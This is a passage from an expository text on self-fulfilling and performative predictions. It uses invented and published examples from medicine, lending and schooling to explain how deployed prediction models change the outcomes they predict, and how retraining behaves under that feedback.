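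### Better discrimination, more deaths

Developers usually test a model for discrimination, which is how well its predictions rank people by outcome, and sometimes for calibration, which is whether predicted rates match observed rates. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

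*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a deliberately simple setting, that a high AUC after a model goes into use can accompany serious harm. The setting has two types of patient, in the same proportions before and after the model is introduced. Beforehand, the hospital treats everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only patients who score above a threshold, which includes one type and excludes the other.

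Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients of type A and 100 of type B, and 60 type-A and 30 type-B patients survive (the numbers are invented). A model fitted to these records gives type A a 60% chance of survival and type B a 30% chance, and both figures are correct. Because the treatment has unpleasant side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. Among the next 100 patients of each type, 60 type-A patients survive again, but only 10 of the untreated type-B patients do.

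The AUC is calculated by pairing every survivor with every patient who died and finding the share of pairs the model ranked correctly, with ties counted as half. Before the change, 90 patients survived and 110 died, which makes 9,900 pairs. In 60 × 70 = 4,200 of them, the survivor was type A and the other patient type B, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,500, both patients were the same type, so they tied. The AUC was therefore (4,200 + 2,250) ÷ 9,900, or 0.65. After the change, it was (5,400 + 1,650) ÷ 9,100, or 0.77.

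| | Everyone treated | Only type A treated | Same rule, model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-A survivors, out of 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Type-B survivors, out of 100 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted survival, type A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Predicted survival, type B | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Total deaths | 110 | 130 | 130 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Calibrated? | Yes | No | Yes |

The AUC rises because it depends on the gap between the two types, and the hospital has widened that gap by taking treatment away from the patients who were already doing worse. More generally, under the assumptions of van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC can never fall, whatever its starting value, when a treatment helps both types and the hospital stops giving it to the type with the lower predicted survival.

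A calibration check would catch the problem at first, because the model predicted that 30% of type-B patients would survive and 10% did. But the usual response to a badly calibrated model is to retrain it. Retraining uses the 20 extra deaths as evidence that type-B patients do badly, so the new model gives them a 10% chance of survival. The hospital's rule still excludes them, and every prediction now matches the records. Someone comparing the new model with the original would find equally good calibration and better discrimination.

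Counting survivors would reveal the change, since there were 90 before and 70 after, though in a real hospital other things would have changed too. The new rule also freed 100 courses of treatment, so it might be defensible if the treatment was scarce and could save more than 20 people elsewhere. The AUC would be 0.77 whether or not the rule was a mistake, so it can't be used to judge the rule.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a medical version, also hypothetical, in which a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. It reserves the therapy for those with the longest expected survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre treats the patients who benefit least. In numerical experiments with treatments that help on average and don't have extreme effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful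 rules that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The experiments used no patient data, so they show that the harm is possible but not how common it is. Doctors do use decision rules of this kind, such as prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer, to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

### When a falling AUC is good news

The same arithmetic lowers a model's AUC when its warnings succeed. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have heart attacks without treatment. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. A clinic then gives the high-risk group a preventive drug, and their heart attacks fall from 40 to 20. The AUC drops to 0.60. If the drug had cut their heart attacks to 10, the same as in the low-risk group, the AUC would have been 0.50, no better than chance.

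A clinic that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it and lose the benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility changes how to interpret findings such as those of a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model. A low AUC in that evaluation could mean that the model was poor, or that staff had acted on its warnings in time.

Under the paper's assumptions, one can tell from a change in AUC whether the model helped, provided one also knows who got treatment before the model was used. The paper defines a model as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the model is in use, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The table gives the results, with survival and heart attacks as examples.

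| Outcome predicted | Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Everyone | Likely survivors | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival | No one | Likely survivors | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Everyone | High-risk people | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | No one | High-risk people | Harm | Benefit |

Under the table's assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the gap must come from that group. Few real hospitals meet these assumptions, because doctors were usually treating some patients and not others before the model was introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to check afterwards whether a model may have done harm, not to approve a new one.

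### Calibrated before and after

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both on the old records and after deployment has changed no outcomes. Either every patient gets the same treatment as before, or treatment changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. Staying calibrated after deployment is therefore not evidence that a model helped patients, though calibration still seems a safer test than the AUC because it caught the problem in the invented hospital.

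The model gave type B patients a 30% chance of survival, which was correct while the hospital treated them. It would stay correct after the hospital stopped only if their survival rate without treatment were also 30%, which would mean the treatment had never affected their survival. Any decision that changes a group's outcomes therefore makes the old prediction for that group wrong.

This also explains why the retrained model looks so good. Its "old records" come from the period when only type A got treatment, and it keeps that harmful rule in place. Because treatment doesn't change, the model is calibrated both before and after.

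The theorem covers two types of patient. With more types, gains and losses among people who share a score could cancel out, leaving the model calibrated even though it had changed individual outcomes. A model can also be useful without changing treatment, for example by helping a family prepare for a death. Sometimes a model stays well calibrated in use because nobody acted on its predictions. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that clinicians may modify a model's recommendation and that staff may never carry out the treatment a clinician intended. An evaluator therefore has to find out what happened at each of these steps before attributing outcomes to the model.

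### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known medical example comes from a mid-1990s study that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. About one pneumonia patient in ten died. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the study, describes the intended use of the predictions in *Transparent ML* (2017), the slides for a talk. High-risk patients would go into hospital, while low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics and instructions to call if they did not feel better.

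A neural network was the most accurate method. Verma and Gill (2021), summarising the work, give its AUC as 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that assigns each feature a visible weight. Another method produced rules that people could read, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, so the researchers asked them about the rule. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk about the study, reports that the doctors thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care early. Hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, and treated them aggressively. This care worked so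 well that they died less often than other patients.

The prediction was therefore accurate but still dangerous to use. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die with prompt intensive care, and that 20 in 100 would die if they were sent home. (The study measured neither figure.) A model fitted to the records would estimate 5%, which is right for patients who get the usual care. But the hospital would use the estimate to decide whether to give that care, so it also needs the 20%. Counterfactual prediction, covered in a later section, aims to estimate both.

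Acting on the low-risk prediction would have made it wrong, because sending these patients home removes the reason they were low-risk. The extra deaths would have been among people the model ranked as safe, so its AUC would probably have fallen. Monitoring might then have revealed the mistake, but only after patients had died. In the radiotherapy example, monitoring would not reveal the mistake.

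The researchers judged the neural network too risky to use on patients. They chose logistic regression, though it was less accurate, because they could see and adjust the weight it gave to asthma. A neural network fitted to the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. But adjusting a weight corrects only an error that somebody has recognised. The asthma error was easy to spot because the rule contradicted what every doctor knew. Other conditions that get people faster care could also lower their apparent risk, but less obviously.

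The team foresaw the harm and avoided it, although people sometimes tell this story as if an algorithm had sent asthmatics home to die. No feedback loop was involved, since the pattern came from doctors' ordinary decisions before any model was in use. The explanation rests on the doctors' judgement. It is plausible, but nobody could have tested it without withholding care from people with asthma.

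### Life support after cardiac arrest

Intensive care doctors face a harder version of this problem when a patient remains unconscious after a cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a 62-year-old man, Hans, whose tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

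Deaths after doctors withdraw treatment therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the prognosis was right. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* reports that 68 of 69 patients died in hospital after doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis. About as many would have died even if ten of the prognoses had been wrong.

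Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate whether patients who died could have recovered with continued treatment, which could not be determined from their records. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the study included them because doctors might have withheld some treatments from them too. A small group drawn from 38 international experts reviewed each case, and each expert in the group then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

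At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of the cases, but all the experts on the case did so in only 15.9%. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, and all the experts on the case did so for just 18 patients.

These are opinions about what might have happened, and they can't be checked against actual outcomes. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in the same system, where evidence rarely contradicts a pessimistic prognosis. They did recognise 30 patients who had recovered, whose cases Elmer and colleagues had included without revealing the outcome. That is reassuring about their judgement of patients who clearly do well, but less so about doubtful cases.

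Better evidence comes from patients whom doctors kept on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and had no treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. The study checked four warning signs that guidelines recommend looking for: absent eye reflexes, severely abnormal brain waves, no response in the brain to nerve stimulation, and a high blood level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release.

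A single bad sign in the first week sometimes wrongly predicted a poor outcome. Among patients who later did well, eye reflexes had been absent in 5 of the 29 tested, and brain waves had been severely abnormal in 2 of the 19 tested. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had two or more bad signs, and none had a good outcome. With so few patients, that result alone is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 20%. But Goetze and colleagues cite larger Korean and Italian studies, from settings where treatment was rarely or never withdrawn, in which no recommended pair of signs was ever wrong. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed on treatment despite poor findings.

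Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. As a group, these patients had signs at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care, and they did not resemble those who recovered. This is evidence that doctors were not routinely withdrawing treatment from patients who would have woken, although group averages can hide a few exceptions. The treating doctors also knew every patient's test results, which may have affected later care even for those who stayed on life support.

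A prognosis based on two bad signs in the second week looks reliable, whether or not it is self-fulfilling. Many decisions are made sooner or on less evidence. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* covers patients whose resuscitation involved a machine that takes over the circulation. Doctors decided to limit treatment after a median of two days, and a poor neurological outlook was the reason in 58.8% of 510 cases. Guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before making a neurological prognosis. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

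Preventable deaths are most plausible among these early and uncertain cases, but none of the studies shows how many there were, if any. Withdrawing treatment is not always wrong when a patient has a small chance of recovery, since families may decline treatment based on what the patient would have wanted. Radboudumc's *bias in research on neuroprognostication* notes that clinicians consider self-fulfilling prophecies unavoidable, because the alternative would keep some people alive in conditions they would never have accepted. The timing of withdrawal can improve, however. The protocol for a current trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, does not allow doctors to withdraw treatment because of a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment from 72 hours onwards.

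The prognoses in these studies came from doctors. A predictive model fitted to the same hospitals' records would associate certain signs with death, without distinguishing deaths caused by the patients' condition from deaths caused by the decision. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2023) warns that wider use of machine learning could make such prophecies systematic. One doctor's excessive pessimism affects that doctor's patients, but a model could spread the same error to every hospital that uses it. This harm has not yet been documented.

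*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. That would help only if hospitals recorded which decisions a prediction had influenced, and the remaining patients would be an unusual group. Elmer and colleagues raise a similar problem with excluding everyone who died after withdrawal of life support, because doctors chose those patients based on the same signs the model uses. At the other extreme, counting all the uncertain deaths as possible recoveries would raise the share of good outcomes in their data from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to guide decisions.

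### People who learn their own score

In all of these medical cases, the prediction works through someone else's decision, but a prediction can also directly affect the person it describes. Bauer and Gill (2023) tested this in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* with 566 people who played the borrower in an online investment game. An investor starts with 10 units of money and can keep them or hand them over. If the investor hands them over, the borrower receives 30 units and can return any amount, including nothing.

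Before the game, borrowers answered a questionnaire, and a machine-learning model used the answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. In one condition, borrowers learned that the investor had seen this prediction before deciding. Each borrower said how much they would return under each possible prediction before seeing their own, so Bauer and Gill could compare how the same people responded to favourable and unfavourable predictions.

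Borrowers who were told nothing about a prediction returned 12.15 units on average. Those told of a favourable prediction returned 13.45. Those told of an unfavourable prediction that the investor had seen and disregarded returned 9.13, so the investor lost money by trusting them. Borrowers who knew that the investor had not seen the unfavourable prediction returned 10.45. The drop therefore came partly from the prediction itself and partly from knowing that the investor had seen it and trusted them anyway.

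Bauer and Gill think that a score gives people a reference point for what others expect of them. Borrowers in the control group guessed that the investor expected about 12.6 units back, but those with an unfavourable public score guessed 5.8. An investor who ignores an unfavourable score may also seem to care little about repayment, which gives the borrower an excuse to keep more. Borrowers did not use this excuse when human experts made the unfavourable prediction, and returned 12.03 units. They may have seen the investor's decision to overrule an expert as a kindness they should return.

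The score had a significant effect on repayments only when it was wrong about the person. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to classify borrowers by whether they were generally inclined to return favours. Borrowers with that inclination repaid 31% less when the model predicted that they would be selfish, and those without it repaid 32% more when the model predicted that they would be generous. A false prediction can therefore raise repayments as well as lower them, although a lender could hardly adopt a policy of overstating people's generosity.

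The model's measured accuracy rose because people's outcomes moved towards their incorrect scores. The same model was 19.4% more accurate when both borrowers and investors knew the scores than when borrowers did not. An auditor who saw only the higher figure would overestimate how well the model could predict what these people would have done without the scores.

The experiment changed behaviour, but under conditions that made change easy. Each unit was worth ten cents, the players met once, and nobody could punish a borrower who kept everything. The survey question was also a rough guide to character, correctly predicting behaviour in the control group only 63% of the time. A real borrower with a bad score still faces late fees and a damaged credit record, so the effect on loan repayments is likely to be smaller. Bauer and Gill expect milder forms of it, such as a borrower who pays late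 or a new employee who makes less effort after learning that an algorithm predicted they would perform poorly.

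## What happens when the model is retrained on its own effects

When a lender keeps retraining its model on records that the model's scores have influenced, the predictions might settle, swing back and forth or move to an extreme. They can settle only if some prediction stays correct after people react to it. Social scientists were debating whether such predictions exist long before model retraining began.

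### A forecast that survives its own publication

Morgenstern thought that publishing an economic forecast would make it wrong. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's work on elections from the same period showed that a published forecast can still come true.

Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's vote share, p, and some voters respond by switching to whoever is behind. If the candidate's actual share is then 0.66 − 0.2p (an invented rule), a forecast of 60% produces 54%, a forecast of 50% produces 56%, and a forecast of 55% produces exactly 55%.

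Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to explain why at least one forecast must equal the result that follows it, provided that results change continuously with forecasts. The drawing is a square with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and results from 0 to 1 up the side. The diagonal contains every point where the result equals the forecast. The response curve shows R(p), the result that follows a forecast p. It starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If R is continuous (it has no sudden jumps), the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point p = R(p). Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

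The argument proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

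The more serious problem for predictive models is that decision rules are often discontinuous. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid example. If the forecast chance of an outbreak is above one half, the authorities act and prevent it. Otherwise they do nothing and it happens. So every possible forecast is wrong. A pair of forecasts, one for each possible action, would be right.

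The bank's price bands also create jumps, but with a different result. The van driver has a 6% chance of default at the lower interest rate and 8% at the higher one. The bank reserves the lower rate for predictions under 5%, so a prediction of 6% gets her the higher rate, which raises her chance of default to 8%. The only prediction that can come true is therefore 8%. A slightly safer borrower, whose chances are 4% and 6%, has two correct predictions, since 4% earns her the lower rate and 6% the higher one. The bank's records will match whichever of the two it starts with.

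### Stable is not the same as best

The fixed-point argument concerns one public number, but a bank's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to such models in the paper that founded the field of performative prediction. Their main tool is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters θ, the numbers that fitting adjusts.

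The map depends only on the current model, so the same model always produces the same data, no matter how often the bank has used it or what came before. In reality, a borrower's default under last year's model still affects this year's data. Later work relaxes the assumption that only the current model matters, but most of the results below rely on it.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ predicts a case z, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it fits the data its own use produces:

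θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss on its own data:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

To test whether its model is stable, the bank holds the data fixed and checks whether another model would have predicted the same cases better, but finding the optimal model requires accounting for how a different model would have changed the cases.

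Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias responds to the prediction, and their formulas apply equally well to people. Suppose two groups are the same size and, when the model predicts 50% for everyone, some outcome occurs for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. For every 10 points a prediction moves away from 50%, the actual rate moves 2 points in the same direction.

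| | Predicted rates | Actual rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum | 83.3% and 16.7% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.183 |

The optimum's predictions are exaggerated and wrong on average for both groups. It still has the lower error because the exaggeration pushes the two groups' rates further apart, and rates close to 0 or 100% are easier to predict than rates near the middle. The word "optimum" is therefore rather misleading, since it refers only to the least prediction error. The people in the second group may or may not welcome the fall in their rate.

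A bank can check for stability with data it already has, by fitting a new model to current records and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Checking for optimality is much harder, because current records don't contain the data needed. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the bank would have to compare its model with every other possible model, each judged on the data that model would produce.

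### When retraining converges

Retraining means replacing θ_t, the model in use, with θ_{t+1}, the model that best fits the data θ_t produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeating this step converges to a single stable point when the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss.

ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's" distance, the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into the other. β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. γ is the least curvature of the loss, which describes how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. If εβ/γ is below 1, then after k retrainings

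‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

Suppose the bank could start from either of two models that are a distance d apart. The two resulting sets of data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two loss curves differ by at most βεd. The more sharply a loss curve bends, the less a given change in slope moves its lowest point, and here that point moves by at most βεd/γ. The distance between the two retrained models is therefore at most εβ/γ times the original distance, so retraining brings them closer together whenever εβ/γ is below 1. If one of them is the stable point, which retraining doesn't move, the other must then approach it.

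If each retraining multiplies the remaining distance by 0.5, ten retrainings reduce it about a thousandfold. If the factor is 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 retrainings, which is 66 years for a bank that retrains once a year.

Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, which has no curvature. Any slope in the loss puts the best fit at one end of the permitted range. The data then change in response and reverse the slope, so retraining jumps between the two ends forever, however weak the feedback. When the conditions do hold, the stable point is also close to the performative optimum, at a distance of at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as the data change.

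Decision thresholds violate the sensitivity condition. Suppose a school tutors every pupil whose predicted chance of dropping out is above 20%, and one group of pupils has a 30% chance of dropping out without tutoring and a 10% chance with it. If the model predicts 30% for these pupils, they get tutoring and 10% drop out. When the model is retrained the next year, it predicts 10%, so the tutoring stops and 30% drop out. With yearly retraining, the school withdraws effective tutoring every other year because the tutoring lowered the pupils' predicted risk.

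Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", citing thresholds in medicine and education. They also report a 2026 proof that, when feedback is strong, finding even one stable model can be PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. The theorem is best read as describing what happens when feedback is weak, and a bank can't assume that its own feedback is weak.

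### Stable signals and feedback strength

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a simpler model in which feedback can have any strength. For people with given features,

average outcome = s + b × prediction.

Here s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal. The other term, b, is the feedback strength, or how far the average outcome moves when the prediction moves by one unit. If the bank fits its model by squared error and has plenty of data, the next prediction is simply the average outcome under the current one. A prediction that reproduces itself must satisfy p = s + bp, so the stable point is

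s/(1 − b).

Each retraining multiplies the distance from this point by b. Retraining therefore reaches it when b lies between −1 and 1. (In this model the theorem's ratio εβ/γ is just the size of b.)

A hypothetical lender accepts every applicant and raises the interest rate smoothly with predicted risk. At the lowest rate, 6% of one group and 9% of another would default. Because a higher rate makes the loan cost more, each extra percentage point of predicted default raises actual default by half a point, so b = 0.5. These figures and the other two rows of the table are invented.

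| s | b | Predictions of the first four models | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 | 6%, 9%, 10.5%, 11.25% | 12% |
| 9% | 0.5 | 9%, 13.5%, 15.75%, 16.88% | 18% |
| 6% | −0.5 | 6%, 3%, 4.5%, 3.75% | 4% |
| 6% | 0.2 | 6%, 7.2%, 7.44%, 7.49% | 7.5% |

The first model learns from loans made at the lowest rate, and it predicts that 6% of the first group and 9% of the other group will default. The lender sets interest rates based on these predictions, and the higher rates cause more defaults. In the first group 9% now default, so the second model predicts 9% for that group. With further retraining, the predictions climb towards 12% for the first group and 18% for the other, which widens the gap between them from 3 percentage points to 6. The final model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, although the lender's own prices cause half of the defaults in each.

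This is amplifying feedback, but its effect doesn't grow without limit. The starting prediction doesn't affect the final one, unlike in the urn model of police patrols, where unequal initial records could skew patrols forever. A lender that began by predicting 40% for the first group would also come down to 12%.

With b = −0.5, a higher prediction lowers the outcome it predicts, as might happen if a high score brought a borrower free debt advice. For the group with s = 6%, the predictions alternate above and below 4% with each retraining and eventually settle there. For the group with s = 9% they settle at 6%, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 3 points to 2.

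The first and last rows of the table seem to me the most troubling for anyone who audits such a model. The two groups have the same s, so they would default equally often without the model's influence. They end up at 12% and 7.5% because the group at 12% is more sensitive to the price of credit, perhaps because its members have less in savings. Feedback can also reverse the ranking of two groups. A group with s = 7% and b = 0.2 settles at 8.75%, below the 12% of a group whose underlying risk is lower.

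When b is above 1, the formula still gives a stable point, but retraining moves the predictions away from it. With s = 6% and b = 1.5, the stable point would be −12%, which is not a possible default rate, and the predictions run 6%, 15%, 28.5%, 48.75%, 79%. The relationship must stop being linear somewhere before 100%. When b is below −1, the stable point may be a plausible default rate, but the predictions never settle there. With b = −1.5 it is 2.4%, and a lender that starts at 3% gets 1.5%, 3.75%, 0.375% and then 5.4%.

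Hardt's result holds however the mix of applicants changes, because the best prediction for one kind of applicant doesn't depend on how many of the other kinds apply. But every kind has to keep appearing in the records. With a 10% cut-off, this lender would refuse everyone in the first group once its third model predicted 10.5% for them, and it would then get no new records for that group.

### Buying convergence with a penalty

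Statisticians often penalise large predictions or coefficients so that a model doesn't fit noise, a technique called regularisation. Hardt uses the penalty to control feedback instead. The lender now chooses the prediction that minimises

(prediction − outcome)² + δ × prediction²,

where δ is the size of the penalty. Each new prediction is then (s + b × current prediction)/(1 + δ), and retraining converges whenever b is smaller in size than 1 + δ. However strong the feedback, a large enough δ will tame it. The predictions settle at

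s/(1 + δ − b).

The drawback is that the predictions are too low. At the new resting point, the average outcome is always 1 + δ times the prediction. With a penalty of 0.5, the first group in the table settles at a prediction of 6%, while 9% default. A lender that prices loans on the 6% will lose money, but its borrowers are better off than under the accurate model, where 12% default.

The penalty pulls predictions towards zero, so the result also depends on which outcome the lender predicts. If it predicts repayment instead of default, with the same borrowers and the same penalty, the predicted repayment rate settles at 44%, while 66% of borrowers actually repay. Default is then 34%, up from 9% when the model predicted default. A lender could avoid this by pulling predictions towards a rate other than zero, but it would have to choose that rate.

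Hardt acknowledges that the penalised predictions preserve the ranking but not the absolute numbers. If b is the same for everyone, they keep people in the order of their stable signals. If b is known, the lender can also convert the predictions back to the original stable point. Where only the order matters, rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining also works for positive feedback of any strength. Hardt gives the example of a platform where a click is 90% due to an item's position on the page and 10% due to its quality. Repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality.

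That result is encouraging for a video platform, but it applies less well to lending, where a 10% cut-off needs a correct number and b probably varies between people. A stable signal is also stable only in the sense that the current model doesn't cause it. If earlier lenders left one group poorer, that history is part of s, and retraining will recover it.

### Reading feedback strength from two retrainings

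In Hardt's model, the lender can work out b without waiting for convergence. It needs three successive models, which means two retrainings. The change from the first model to the second passes through the loop once and comes back multiplied by b/(1 + δ), so

b = (1 + δ) × (second change)/(first change).

With no penalty, the first group's predictions rise from 6% to 9% to 10.5%. The changes are 3 points and 1.5 points, so b = 1.5/3 = 0.5. Then s = 9 − 0.5 × 6 = 6%, and the lender can immediately calculate the stable point of 12%. It can do this separately for each group and discover that two groups with the same predictions today differ in how strongly they react.

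The calculation fails if the first change is zero, because once a model has settled, the lender can't tell from its predictions how it got there. It also fails if the world changes between retrainings. Suppose a mild recession raises s from 6% to 7% after the second model goes into use. The third model predicts 11.5% instead of 10.5%, so the changes are 3 points and 2.5 points. The lender would infer that b is 0.83 and expect predictions to settle at 24%, when they would actually settle at 14%. A drift in b causes the same kind of problem, and Hardt shows that the sequence of predictions can't separate these causes without further assumptions.

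The formula also assumes unlimited data. With only 10,000 loans a year, chance typically moves a default rate near 11% by about 0.3 points. By the fourth retraining, the first group's prediction should change by less than 0.4 points, so a ratio of two such changes is mostly noise. The method works best early on, while the predictions are still changing a lot, and better still if the lender changes them deliberately.

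### Always accurate, and sometimes useless

None of this helps with the school that has a 20% threshold, where no single prediction is right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, by Juan Perdomo, solves that case by making the model's predictions partly random. It covers outcome feedback, in which a prediction can influence a person's outcome but not the features used to make the prediction. For instance, a prediction doesn't change a pupil's past grades. The outcome can depend on the prediction in any way, including with sudden jumps.

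Perdomo proved that an efficient algorithm can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, both overall and within specified groups and ranges of predictions. This property is called multicalibration, and a model that has it is also stable. The remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had shown only that correct predictions exist, and only for continuous responses.

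The technique is defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes it as a game in which the forecaster keeps its errors small whatever outcomes occur. Before each prediction, the algorithm uses its past errors for similar people and similar predictions. If outcomes were higher than predicted in one range and lower in another, it picks a value in between, where the past errors balance. If they were higher everywhere, it predicts 100%. The final model draws one of the algorithm's earlier versions at random for each person.

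At the school, predictions below 20% turn out too low, because those pupils get no tutoring and 30% drop out. Predictions above 20% turn out too high, because those pupils are tutored. Retraining therefore moves the predictions toward the threshold, until the algorithm predicts slightly under 20% half the time and slightly over 20% the other half. On average 20% of the pupils drop out, as predicted, but the school is choosing at random which of a set of identical pupils to help.

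An auditor who compared pupils just above the threshold with pupils just below it would find that 10% of one group drop out and 30% of the other. The guarantee doesn't rule out this gap, because it covers only tests that change gradually with the prediction.

Farina and Perdomo show that random mixtures of models can also be made stable however features respond to the model, as long as the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). The obstacle is that their method requires an organisation to try many models on real people. The number of deployments is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and they prove that at high accuracy no method can do much better. They note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A lender that waits three years to see each loan finish would take far longer to try the same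 number of models.

Perdomo then gives an example in which the accuracy guarantee is worth little. The model has no information that distinguishes one person from another. If it predicts a rate of 50% or less, the outcome occurs 1 percentage point more often than predicted, and if it predicts more than 50%, the outcome occurs 1 point less often. A model that mixes predictions of 50% and slightly above 50% is calibrated, passes every gradual test, and is stable. But its average squared error is 0.25, the same as for predicting 50% on a coin toss, and no other model in this setting has a larger error.

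Suppose the outcome is dropping out of school. Predicting 0% for every pupil would result in 1% dropping out, with an error of 0.01. That model would be slightly wrong about everyone but would keep 99% of pupils in school, whereas the calibrated model leaves half of them dropping out. Selecting for lower prediction error would not reliably lead the school to the model that predicts 0%, because predicting 100% for every pupil also has an error of 0.01, and 99% of pupils then drop out.

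## The difference between learning about people and steering them

The two low-error models in the school example could not distinguish between pupils. Each predicted accurately because using it led nearly all the pupils to the same outcome.

Steering means improving a model's score by changing people's behaviour or circumstances, whereas learning improves it by describing them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two by splitting the error of a model in use. Suppose an organisation now uses model φ and is considering model θ. Let R(θ, φ) be θ's average error on the data that φ's use produces. Then

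R(θ, θ) = R(θ, φ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(θ, φ)].

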